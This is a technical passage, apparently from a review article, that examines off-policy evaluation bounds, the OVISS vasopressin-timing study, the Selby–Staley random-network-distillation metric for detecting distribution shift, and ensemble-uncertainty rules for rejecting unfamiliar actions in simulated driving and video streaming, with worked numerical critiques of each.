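Because the estimate is this noisy, the operator needs a margin of safety. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected return. The operator adopts the policy only if the bound exceeds the return of the present controller. Otherwise the operator keeps the present controller, whether the new policy is poor or there are too few data to tell. At the 95% level, a policy that is no better than the present controller has at most a 5% chance of passing. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, also by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, lets the user set any performance floor and confidence level.

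The bound is hard to make tight because a few trajectories could have enormous weights. If b is the largest possible value of wR, a standard bound is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i R_i - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where δ is the accepted probability of error. Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ratio at a single step could be almost 3, so over 20 steps the weight could exceed a billion. The average of wR over 100,000 trajectories was 0.191, and the largest value was only about 316. But the formula has to allow for the billion, and the "lower bound" it gave was −5.8 million.

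Their solution is to cut every value of wR down to a ceiling c. Since this can only reduce the mean, a lower bound on the new mean is also a lower bound on the old one. With Y<sub>i</sub> = min(w<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub>, c) and V the sample variance of the Y<sub>i</sub>, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Y_i \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

A low ceiling c discards real return, but a high one increases the two penalties. Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest, because using the same data for both would invalidate the guarantee. For the car, the best ceiling was about 100, and the bound rose to 0.154.

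The method still needs a lot of data. In a simulator built from a company's website records, the present advertising policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one earned 0.086, which is 12% better. The bound for the new policy needed 2 million trajectories to reach 0.077, just enough to justify adopting it. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data, but a hospital can't. The guarantee also requires the true probabilities of the recorded actions, which a hospital can only estimate.

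*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that exact bounds of this kind need too much data for fields where data is scarce, such as robotics, and uses the bootstrap instead. This method repeatedly resamples the recorded data with replacement, computes an estimate from each new data set, and uses the spread of those estimates as an interval. It can give a reasonable answer with far fewer records, but it can't account for anything missing from them. In the example with five matching successes, every resampled data set that includes a match gives a weighted estimate of 100%, so the bootstrap interval would run from 100% to 100%.

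### Separating recoverable actions from fatal ones

For many robots, the trajectory weight isn't usable. A robot that moves its gripper by continuous amounts will almost never repeat a recorded action exactly, and the earlier policy's action probabilities may be unknown. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) therefore addresses the easier task of ranking policies.

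Their method is for tasks that end in either success or failure. An action is feasible if an ideal policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic if even an ideal policy could not. Let ε be the chance that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice at a given step, averaged over the T steps of the episode. Let c now be the largest chance that bad luck ruins the attempt after a feasible action. Then

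$$\text{success rate} \ge 1 - T(\varepsilon + c)$$

With T = 10, ε = 1% and no bad luck, the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time.

The records don't label catastrophic actions. If an episode succeeded, every action in it was feasible. If it failed, one action may have ruined it or the attempt may have been unlucky, and the earlier actions may have been fine. Irpan and colleagues borrow a technique for learning from data in which only some positive examples have labels. The version that worked best on the robot, SoftOPC, reduces to

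$$\text{SoftOPC} = \big(\text{mean } Q \text{ in successful episodes}\big) - \big(\text{mean } Q \text{ in all episodes}\big)$$

where Q is the value function from which the policy chooses its actions. A function that averages 0.8 in the successful episodes and 0.5 overall scores 0.3. The score isn't an estimate of the success rate, but it should be higher for better policies.

They tested it on a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin using camera images. They took 15 models, seven of them trained purely in simulation, and scored each on 4,000 recorded episodes from real robots, 40% of them successful. They also measured each model's real success rate, which ranged from 17% to 91%. The rank correlation between score and success rate was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the usual training error. Another measure, based on how much better each recorded action looked than the policy's own choice,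 had a correlation of about 0.8 in simulation but 0.50 on the real robot.

This is good evidence that the score can pick out models worth testing on a robot. It is much weaker evidence that the score can justify deploying a model without a test, because ranking models with success rates between 17% and 91% doesn't show that the score can tell 98% from 99.5%. The score also covers only recorded actions, so a network could rate all of those sensibly and still give its highest value to a catastrophic action that nobody had tried. Irpan and colleagues call it a strong assumption that errors on the recorded data reflect the policy's own errors. Randomness also weakens the method. In a toy problem, the rank correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.18 when the environment replaced 60% of the policy's actions with random ones.

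### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) describe a large medical application, the OVISS study, in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in *JAMA*. Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors usually treat it with norepinephrine first. The policy decides each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to add a second drug, vasopressin.

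The study used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The policy was trained on 3,608 of them. It was evaluated on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere. For the patients from elsewhere, the policy recommended vasopressin in 87% of cases, while doctors had given it in 31%. The policy also tended to recommend starting vasopressin earlier than doctors did, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine.

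Kalimouttou and colleagues used the weighted estimator and found that the policy's mean reward was 31 higher than the doctors', with a 95% bootstrap interval of 15 to 52. In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the interval was −48 to 129. In a separate analysis, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when a patient's treatment in a given hour matched the policy's recommendation (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

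Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy also recommended it, 338 (14%) received it in the hour the policy would have started it. The policy recommended the drug for 8,884 outside patients, so at most 4% of them got it at the recommended time. The trajectory weight above would be zero for the rest. The main article gives no effective sample size, which *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of similar methods for patients on heart pumps, recommends reporting with every estimate. The reviewer in The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a clinicians' review of the study, notes that the death analysis capped extreme weights without saying how many. The reviewer also suspects that doctors and the policy agree mostly on clear-cut cases, which would leave the least evidence for difficult ones.

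The result also depends on how the study defined reward. The policy lost 20 points if the patient died and gained 1 for each hour the patient survived, with further points when the patient's measurements improved. As The Bottom Line points out, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours therefore gives the policy the same total from the death and survival terms as one who dies there after 44. The results were no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the parts of the reward equal weight or used two-hour steps.

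### What the records leave out

All these estimators assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. An unrecorded factor that influenced both is called a hidden confounder. Suppose (with invented numbers) that surgeons have drained the infection in half of all patients, that 20% of these die compared with 60% of the others, and that the records don't mention drainage. Doctors give a drug that has no effect early to 80% of the drained patients and 20% of the rest. Of those who get it early, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% die. An evaluator would predict 28% mortality for a policy of always giving the drug early, but the true figure is 40%. The effective sample size would be half of all the records, which is large enough to raise no concern, and more records would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

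Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, list antibiotics and control of the source of infection among the important factors missing from OVISS. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report an E-value of 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor could explain the whole association with mortality if it were linked to both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. By the same calculation, risk ratios of about 1.27 would bring the upper end of the interval to no effect. In the invented example, drainage changes the risk of death threefold.

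In the study's favour, the association was similar across the outside data sets. A check on an outcome that the drug shouldn't affect, whether death came in an odd or even hour, also found nothing significant. But this check can only reveal confounders that also affect that outcome, and drainage probably doesn't. Murray and colleagues consider the apparent benefit larger than earlier evidence suggests, since randomised trials of this family of drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials don't settle whether better timing would help. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors use the policy at the bedside.

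A high E-value isn't enough to show that a policy is better, either. Rhee, who works for a medical AI company, found that a learned policy for stroke drugs beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the study's reward scale, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of about 18. Rhee then subtracted the part of each patient's outcome that could be predicted from their condition on arrival. This shouldn't change a true difference between two policies, because the patients arrive in the same condition under both. But the estimate fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery, which may account for part of the fall.

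## How can one number show that conditions have changed since training?

The Selby–Staley metric checks whether current conditions still match those of training while the policy runs. Tests and recorded data can help an operator decide whether to deploy a policy, but they can't show this. The metric uses a signal from a technique called random network distillation to give the episode so far a single number, d, between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that the episode looks typical of training. Once d falls below a cut-off such as 0.005, another controller takes over.

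### Copying a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced the technique to help agents explore. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns each state s into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers, g(s). The predictor network trains on the states that the agent visits and learns to produce the same list. Its training minimises the squared error

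$$\lVert \hat g(s) - g(s) \rVert^2$$

where ĝ(s) is the predictor's output. With practice, the predictor copies the target closely on familiar states. It has had no practice on unfamiliar ones, so its error there tends to be larger.

Burda and colleagues added this error to the game's reward as a bonus, which drew the agent towards states it had rarely seen. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

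The predictor learns to copy the output of a random network rather than to predict something useful, such as the next image, because the next image may be unpredictable however much data the agent has. An agent rewarded for such errors could keep watching static on a television. The random network's output depends only on the current input, so this kind of randomness does not affect the error. Burda and colleagues also choose a target network that the predictor can represent, which avoids errors from a predictor that is too simple. Training may still fail to find a good copy, so the error can be high on a familiar state that the predictor has learned badly.

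A predictor could also learn too well. If it copied the target on every possible input, the error would always be zero and couldn't be used to detect a change. To test for this, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mixing many zeros with varying numbers of another digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. They concluded that ordinary training doesn't make predictors generalise too well. However, a different digit is a much larger change than, say, a slightly lighter background.

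Some theory now supports reading the error as epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of data). In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared it with the disagreement within a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the mean squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 such networks. A single target-predictor pair with 256 outputs would therefore replace an ensemble of 257 networks for estimating this variance. The proof requires the target and predictor to have the same architecture, and it is not yet known how far the result holds at ordinary widths.

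### From exploration bonus to monitor

Selby and Staley train the two distillation networks alongside the policy, on the same states, but use their error only after training has finished. Burda and colleagues gave these networks their own image processing, whereas Selby and Staley have them share one feature extractor with the policy and the value estimate. The feature extractor is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features, and only the policy's training shapes these features.

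The monitor shares the policy's features because it should react to changes that affect the agent's behaviour. If the policy has learned to ignore clouds, for example, new clouds needn't raise an alarm. The drawback is that the monitor also misses anything the features leave out, including a new obstacle that the policy doesn't detect.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, give some evidence for measuring distillation error on a controller's internal features rather than on its raw inputs. They trained a controller to push a simulated mass to a goal and mapped both errors over a wide area. The error on the features roughly followed how much experience the controller had of each place, while the error on the raw inputs did not.

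Selby and Staley's score for step t is the mean of the 256 differences between the target's outputs and the predictor's:

$$o_t = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\big(g_i(s_t) - \hat g_i(s_t)\big)$$

As written, this formula lets positive and negative errors cancel. If all 256 errors were 0.3 in size with random signs, their mean would typically be only about 0.02 from zero. Squaring each error before averaging, as Burda and colleagues do, would prevent this. Zanger and colleagues also relate the squared error to ensembles.

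### Making the target harder to copy

Selby and Staley found that, when trained with plain distillation, the predictor extrapolated too well to backgrounds slightly lighter than those in training. They therefore replaced each target output p with sin(βp), where a larger β makes the sine oscillate faster.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that p lies between 0 and 0.2 on training states and rises to 0.8 in a new setting, and that the predictor extrapolates in a straight line. If p itself follows a straight line, the plain predictor outputs 0.8 and its error is zero. With β = 3, the target is sin(3p), which is close to 3p when p is small, so the predictor continues that line and outputs 2.4 in the new setting. The correct value is sin(2.4), or 0.68, so the error is 1.7.

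A very large β would spoil the score, because the predictor also has to cope with ordinary variation within training. Take two similar states, and suppose that across random draws of the target network, p has a standard normal distribution at each, with a correlation of ρ between them. The correlation between the two values of sin(βp) is then

$$\frac{\sinh(\beta^2\rho)}{\sinh(\beta^2)}$$

For ρ = 0.9, this is 0.87 at β = 1 and 0.41 at β = 3, but less than 0.0001 at β = 10. At β = 10, learning the target's value at one state therefore barely helps the predictor at the other. The predictor makes large errors on any state it wasn't trained on, even under normal conditions, so large errors no longer indicate a real change. The best value of β depends on the features and how widely p varies, so β = 3 may not suit another policy. Selby and Staley say they have no way to predict the sine term's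 effect in advance.

The design of the fixed target network matters in other applications too. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) used the error to discourage unfamiliar actions when a policy learns from recorded data. Earlier work had found that the error didn't distinguish unfamiliar actions from familiar ones well enough. They traced the problem to how the target network combined the state with the action, and found that a different way of combining them worked well.

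### From step scores to d

The score is noisy from step to step, so Selby and Staley base the decision on its average over an episode. They first run the trained policy for 250 clean episodes, average the scores within each episode, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 250 averages.

In a new episode, the full average isn't known until the end, so they estimate it as the scores arrive, using a Kalman filter. This is a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate m and a variance P, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. For a quantity that stays constant, each new score updates them as follows:

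$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + K(o_t - m), \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)P$$

R is the variance of the noise in a single score. When the estimate is very uncertain, K is close to 1 and a new score moves the estimate a lot. As P shrinks, each new score moves it less.

Selby and Staley start the filter at the first score, with a variance of (6σ)². They don't give the noise settings, and they say that other smoothing methods would also work. If R is also (6σ)², the estimate is the running average of the scores, and its variance after t steps is 36σ²/t.

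They then measure how far the estimate is from the clean mean, in standard deviations, and convert the distance to a probability:

$$z = \frac{|m - \mu|}{\sigma}, \qquad d = 2\big(1 - \Phi(z)\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the clean mean is 0.020, the standard deviation is 0.002 and the filtered value is 0.0262. Then z = 0.0062/0.002 = 3.1 and d is about 0.002. This is below the cut-off of 0.005, so the policy loses control. The cut-off corresponds to z = 2.81, so any filtered value below 0.0144 or above 0.0256 raises an alarm.

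Selby and Staley interpret d as the share of clean episodes whose average would be further from the clean mean than the current episode's, so a d of 0.002 would mean 2 in 1,000. This interpretation would be the same for any policy, whereas a threshold on the raw score applies only to the network that produced it. Yoshioka and Hashimoto complain that the range of the distillation error depends on the random starting weights, which dividing by σ corrects. It doesn't address their other complaint, that the error can happen to be small in an unknown state.

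### The Breakout experiment

Selby and Staley tested the metric on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They used the version in Meta Arcade, a set of simple games whose appearance and rules researchers can change. The agent trained for 20 million steps, only on a black background (grey level 0). They then ran 100 episodes at each of seven grey levels, from 0 to 90 in steps of 15, and compared the distributions of the episode averages.

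Without the sine term, the distributions overlapped too much to be useful, and only the most severe shift stood out. Selby and Staley then tried eight values of β between 1 and 10. The sine term separated the grey levels much better, and β = 3 worked best.

Selby and Staley illustrate the full metric with single episodes. In an episode on the black background, the filtered mean stayed within three standard deviations of the clean mean. At grey level 15, the smallest change, d fell below 0.005 at about step 50. They warn against expecting excellent performance at this level but present the episode as one in which the metric worked. They say the metric clearly indicated a change at the other levels. They don't report how often d crossed the cut-off at each level or on the black background, so the experiment gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

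The separation is also probably better than it would be on a new kind of change, because Selby and Staley chose β using the same grey levels they demonstrated the metric on. They acknowledge that they considered only changes they could analyse in this way, and that real changes can't all be predicted. A fairer test would choose β on grey backgrounds and then measure detection on something else, such as a different paddle. Meta Arcade can also alter how a game behaves, but Selby and Staley left such changes for later work because the visible effect might be small.

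Selby and Staley report no game scores on the changed backgrounds, and on their workshop poster they simply define out-of-distribution states as unsafe. This matters to an operator because the agent may have played just as well at grey level 15 as on black, in which case the alarm at step 50 would have removed a working policy. The experiment is evidence only that the metric can detect a change in appearance.

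### Does d mean what it seems to mean?

Reading d as a share of episodes assumes that the episode averages are normally distributed. Only one or two of 250 clean episodes should fall beyond a cut-off of 0.005, so there are almost no data to check that part of the curve. If the distribution had the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), 1.5% of clean episodes would fall beyond the cut-off, three times as many as intended. Ranking the clean episodes, as in conformal calibration, avoids assuming normality but needs 499 of them to support a rate as low as 0.002.

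A second difficulty is that the formula for z divides by σ, which describes complete episodes. Early in an episode, the estimate has an additional error of its own, and z leaves it out. Suppose that each score varies by 6σ, as the filter's starting variance suggests. At the first step, z is then so erratic that about 64% of clean episodes would fall below the cut-off. By step 50, the filter's own variance has fallen to 0.72σ². For a long episode, the correct standard deviation is then

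$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 0.72\sigma^2} \approx 1.31\sigma$$

This correction lowers z in the example from 3.1 to 2.4 and raises d from 0.002 to 0.018, so there is no alarm. Without the correction, about 3.2% of clean episodes would be below the cut-off at step 50, instead of 0.5%. Selby and Staley describe switching the policy off after "some period of time". A waiting period would certainly help, but they don't say how long it should be.

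Even a correct d would be valid for only one check per episode, but the operator checks at every step. With 100 independent checks at a cut-off of 0.005, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 39%. The checks aren't independent, because successive filtered values share most of their data, so the actual chance has to be measured by running the check at every step of new clean episodes. Calibrating on each episode's maximum score, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does, would account for the repeated checks.

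A d of 0.002 also does not mean there is a 99.8% chance that conditions have changed. Suppose conditions change in one episode in 1,000 and the metric always detects it. Checking once per episode with a cut-off of 0.005 will then produce about five false alarms for each true one.

Averaging over the whole episode can also delay alarms when conditions change partway through. In Selby and Staley's tests, the background was already different in the first frame. Suppose instead that the score averages 0.020 for 200 steps and then jumps to 0.030. A running average over the whole episode would need about 256 more steps to pass 0.0256. An average of only the latest 50 scores would pass it after 29, but it would be noisier and so need a wider margin. A filter that allows the mean to drift would also react faster than a running average.

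### Distillation scores and real failures

Later studies have compared distillation scores with task success. Yoshioka and Hashimoto did this with a variant designed to fix the weaknesses they had found. Their two networks start as copies, and training pushes their outputs apart on familiar states and together on random ones. The difference, scaled to between 0 and 1, therefore starts at zero everywhere and rises with experience. They started their simulated controller from a grid of 441 positions, many outside the training area. The controller reached the goal whenever the score at the starting position exceeded 0.5.

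They then trained four controllers, each on starts from a different quarter of the area, and at each step used the one with the highest score. Together, the four reached the goal from every start tested. This is a useful result, but the task is an easy case for a familiarity score. Their first controller reached the goal from every start within the training environment and failed from starts outside it, so the unfamiliar starts were almost exactly the ones where it failed.

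Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested a harder case, in which robots sometimes succeeded in unfamiliar conditions. The robots had learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement. Like Selby and Staley, the researchers applied distillation to the policy's own image features, but they summed the scores over a sliding window. They also measured how scattered the policy's proposed actions were, and raised an alarm only when both scores exceeded their thresholds.

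They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The last column gives the average time to a correct alarm, as a fraction of the maximum episode length.

| Score | Accuracy, five tasks | Accuracy, pushing a T-shaped block | Accuracy, pushing a chair | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
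| Distillation alone | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Action scatter alone | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Both required | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Distillation alone gave early alarms but was a mediocre predictor of failure, and on the T-shaped block it was little better than chance. The combination caught about 91% of failures, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and type of threshold that performed best on these same tasks, so, as with the choice of β, the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Their results do support smoothing, because most successful runs raised an alarm when they used only the current step's score.

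*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with eight other scores, again on robots that had learned by imitation. In simulation, distillation was among the three most accurate scores in 10 of 16 comparisons and the best in 2. On real robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, it was in the top three in 8 of 12 comparisons but never the best.

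There were also false alarms on the real robots. In the folding task, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In the spill task, they gave the robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most of the scores became far too sensitive, in some cases flagging almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were justified, because the successful runs were often slow or jerky. They also tried calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions, but an operator can only do that after discovering the change and collecting the runs.

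When the score is high, an operator can make the policy more cautious instead of switching it off. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent gives more weight to bad outcomes as the distillation error rises. This assumes that states with a high error are more likely to end in failure.

Selby and Staley leave open when the policy should get control back. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question. During training, an expert takes over whenever the error exceeds a threshold. The policy resumes control only after the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, so that the expert doesn't have to make too many brief interventions. A running average over the whole episode would work poorly here, because the unfamiliar steps would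 keep affecting it long after conditions had returned to normal.

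## Can an agent's uncertainty about its own values show which actions to reject?

An agent can estimate how uncertain it is about each action by training several value networks and comparing their estimates. If the networks start with different weights, their estimates tend to be similar for actions with plenty of training data and to differ for the others. The Selby–Staley metric gives one score for the whole situation, while a score for each action allows a smaller correction. For example, a truck's controller could reject an unfamiliar overtaking manoeuvre and still keep the truck in its lane.

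Value uncertainty also takes later steps into account. Suppose two value networks, Q<sub>i</sub> and Q<sub>j</sub>, both satisfy the value equation for a fixed policy on the same recorded steps, and each action has a certain outcome. The reward is the same for both networks, so it cancels when we subtract one equation from the other:

$$Q_i(s,a) - Q_j(s,a) = \gamma\,\big[Q_i(s',a') - Q_j(s',a')\big]$$

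If the policy takes an untried action n steps from now, the present disagreement is γ<sup>n</sup> times the disagreement at that step. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states where the data contain only action a, but the policy takes action b at the third state. With the paper's discount of 0.7, the disagreement at the first state is 0.49 times that at the third. A novelty score for the first state would be low, because both the state and the action are familiar.

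### Why each network gets a random prior

Different starting weights may not produce enough disagreement. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if an agent has never received a reward, all its networks may learn to output zero everywhere, including in states it has never visited. They therefore add a second network, the prior, to each member of the ensemble. The prior has random weights that never change. Member k estimates the value as

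$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

where f<sub>k</sub> is the trainable network, p<sub>k</sub> is the prior and β sets the prior's influence.

Suppose an action has a value of 10 in the data, and the scaled priors of two members are 3 and −2 there. Training moves their f values to 7 and 12, so each member's prior and f value sum to 10. In a new state, the scaled priors are −1 and 4. If the f values stay at 7 and 12, the members' estimates are 6 and 16. They disagree because training adjusted each f to offset its prior only where there were data.

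The members also train on different samples. Each new step of experience has, for example, a 50% chance of entering each member's memory. Each member also computes its own training target from its own estimate of the next state's value. Osband and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. If an uncertain estimate X has to fit an independent uncertain target Y, with means μ and μ<sub>Y</sub> and standard deviations σ and σ<sub>Y</sub>, the expected squared error is

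$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = (\mu-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

This is smallest when σ = 0, so training would remove all uncertainty from the earlier state, however uncertain the later state is. Osband and colleagues prove that random priors and noisy copies of the data together give exact Bayesian uncertainty for linear models with Gaussian noise, but they have no such proof for deep networks.

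### The coefficient-of-variation rule

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used such an ensemble to decide which actions a simulated truck may take. Their measure of uncertainty is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the members' values divided by their mean:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\operatorname{std}_k\, Q_k(s,a)}{\operatorname{mean}_k\, Q_k(s,a)}$$

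The truck takes the action with the highest mean value among those whose c<sub>v</sub> is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes hard.

Here is an invented case with five members and a threshold of 0.02:

| Action | Members' values | Mean | Standard deviation | c<sub>v</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane | 70, 90, 76, 84, 80 | 80 | 6.8 | 0.085 |
| Keep speed | 72, 78, 75, 71, 79 | 75 | 3.2 | 0.042 |
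| Brake gently | 69, 71, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.009 |

Changing lane has the highest mean, but only gentle braking is below the threshold, so the truck brakes gently.

### The truck on the highway

In the experiment, a 16-metre truck drove on a three-lane, one-way highway among 25 cars travelling at 15 to 35 m/s. Training the ten-member ensemble for five million steps took 72 hours, compared with 36 for a single network. Hoel and colleagues tested both agents on 100 new episodes of the same kind as in training. Both learned to complete all 100 without a collision, although the single network had occasional collisions later in training. The c<sub>v</sub> of the ensemble's chosen actions settled at around 0.01 with little spread, so they chose a threshold of 0.02. Because they didn't apply the rule in these episodes, the results don't show whether it prevents collisions.

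They then tested situations that never occurred in training. With an oncoming vehicle, c<sub>v</sub> was above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In another, a vehicle had stopped 300 m ahead in the truck's lane and slower traffic blocked the next one. The single-network agent braked too late and crashed. The ensemble gave keeping speed the highest mean value, which would also have caused a crash. But c<sub>v</sub> rose above the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the truck's 200 m sensor range, and the truck braked hard. At 25 m/s, stopping takes about 78 m at the hard-braking rate of 4 m/s², but 312 m at the gentle rate of 1 m/s².

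In a third case, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the lane the truck would use to overtake. The single-network agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave its highest values to changing lanes, but with a c<sub>v</sub> above 0.025. The c<sub>v</sub> for gentle braking was about 0.015, so the truck braked gently and changed lanes after the car had passed. A threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the collision, and one of 0.01 would have ruled out gentle braking.

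These are early demonstrations on selected scenarios, so they give neither a rate of missed failures nor a false-alarm rate.

### Crossing an intersection

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, tested the same rule where collisions were more common. The agent had to cross an intersection with up to four other cars. It chose four times a second whether to go, give way or follow a particular car. The fallback was to give way with stronger braking than usual. In 100 test episodes, c<sub>v</sub> averaged about 0.04 for the chosen actions and had a 99th percentile of 0.15, so they set the threshold at 0.2.

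The trained ensemble still had occasional collisions in these episodes, and the rule removed all of them. In one collision, the agent had braked too late, and c<sub>v</sub> rose well before the crash. Hoel and colleagues attribute this to rare events within the training conditions. The networks train on too few examples of these events to cancel their priors, so their value estimates still differ.

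100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%, by the formula for clean test runs. The threshold was also set using those episodes, though from their uncertainty scores and not from the collisions.

During training, the other cars had target speeds of 8 to 12 m/s. When Hoel and colleagues raised these to as much as 20 m/s, the rule prevented most of the collisions, and the agent needed the fallback in more episodes. A car that always gave way would probably avoid most collisions too, but it might never cross, so the collision count is only meaningful alongside the number of completed crossings.

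### When the mean value is near zero

The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so when the mean is close to zero it can be large even if the members agree closely. The mean can easily be close to zero at the intersection, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Suppose five members value an action at 0.03, −0.01, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.03. The standard deviation is only 0.021, but the mean is 0.01, so c<sub>v</sub> is 2.1, ten times the threshold. If they value another action at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the standard deviation is more than three times as large, but c<sub>v</sub> is only 0.08 and the action qualifies.

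If the mean is negative, c<sub>v</sub> as defined is also negative. The action then always qualifies, however much the members disagree, so the agent may choose it when it should use the fallback. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean would fix this, but not the problem with means near zero.

The coefficient also depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward with γ = 0.99 raises every value by 100. The ranking of the actions and the disagreement between members stay the same, but the c<sub>v</sub> of 2.1 falls to about 0.0002. Setting a threshold on the standard deviation itself, in units of reward, would avoid this.

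In the intersection study, a value near zero can mean that a crash is about as likely as a successful crossing. Rejecting values near zero may therefore have prevented some collisions by removing low values rather than by detecting disagreement.

### Three signals for video streaming

In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar compared disagreement about values with two other signals of doubt, novelty and disagreement about actions. They tested all three on Pensieve, a learned policy that chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of streamed video. The score rewards high quality and penalises pauses and changes in quality. When a signal indicated doubt, a simple heuristic called Buffer-Based took over.

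To measure novelty, they used a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that contains most of the training data, and applied it to recent network speeds. To measure disagreement about actions, they trained five agents and compared their action probabilities. To measure disagreement about values, they trained five value networks for a single agent, with different starting weights but no random priors. They then adjusted the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well under training conditions.

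With both ensembles, the heuristic takes over when the variation in the disagreement score over the last five steps is too high several times in a row. Taken literally, this rule would miss a large but steady disagreement.

The data came from two real mobile networks and four artificial ones. When training and test data came from the same network, Pensieve alone beat the heuristic in all six cases, and the three guarded versions performed between the two. In the 30 mismatched cases, Pensieve alone was usually worse than the heuristic and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three signals improved its worst, mean and median results.

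Novelty detection had the best worst case and the best mean, while disagreement about values had the best single result. Disagreement about actions had a lower mean than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that agents can learn different but equally good policies and so disagree even in familiar conditions. The calibration then has to set a high threshold, which misses real changes. Their findings, which they call preliminary, don't show that value uncertainty is better than novelty detection.

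### Two signals for human users

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two signals that need no ensemble. They wanted to help people judge an agent that played the Atari game Amidar well but did much worse on average when a single enemy was missing. One signal is the error of the value prediction, added up from the current step N to the end of the episode:

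$$\sum_{t=N}^{\infty} \big|\,Q(s_t,a_t) - V_t\,\big|$$

where V<sub>t</sub> is the actual discounted return from step t. This shows whether the agent's values are correct, which agreement between networks can't. But the return isn't known until the episode ends, so Druce and colleagues ran the game forward to compute it, and an operator can't do that with a real machine. Chance also produces errors. If an action leads to +1 or −1 with equal probability, its correct value is 0, and the prediction is off by 1 every time.

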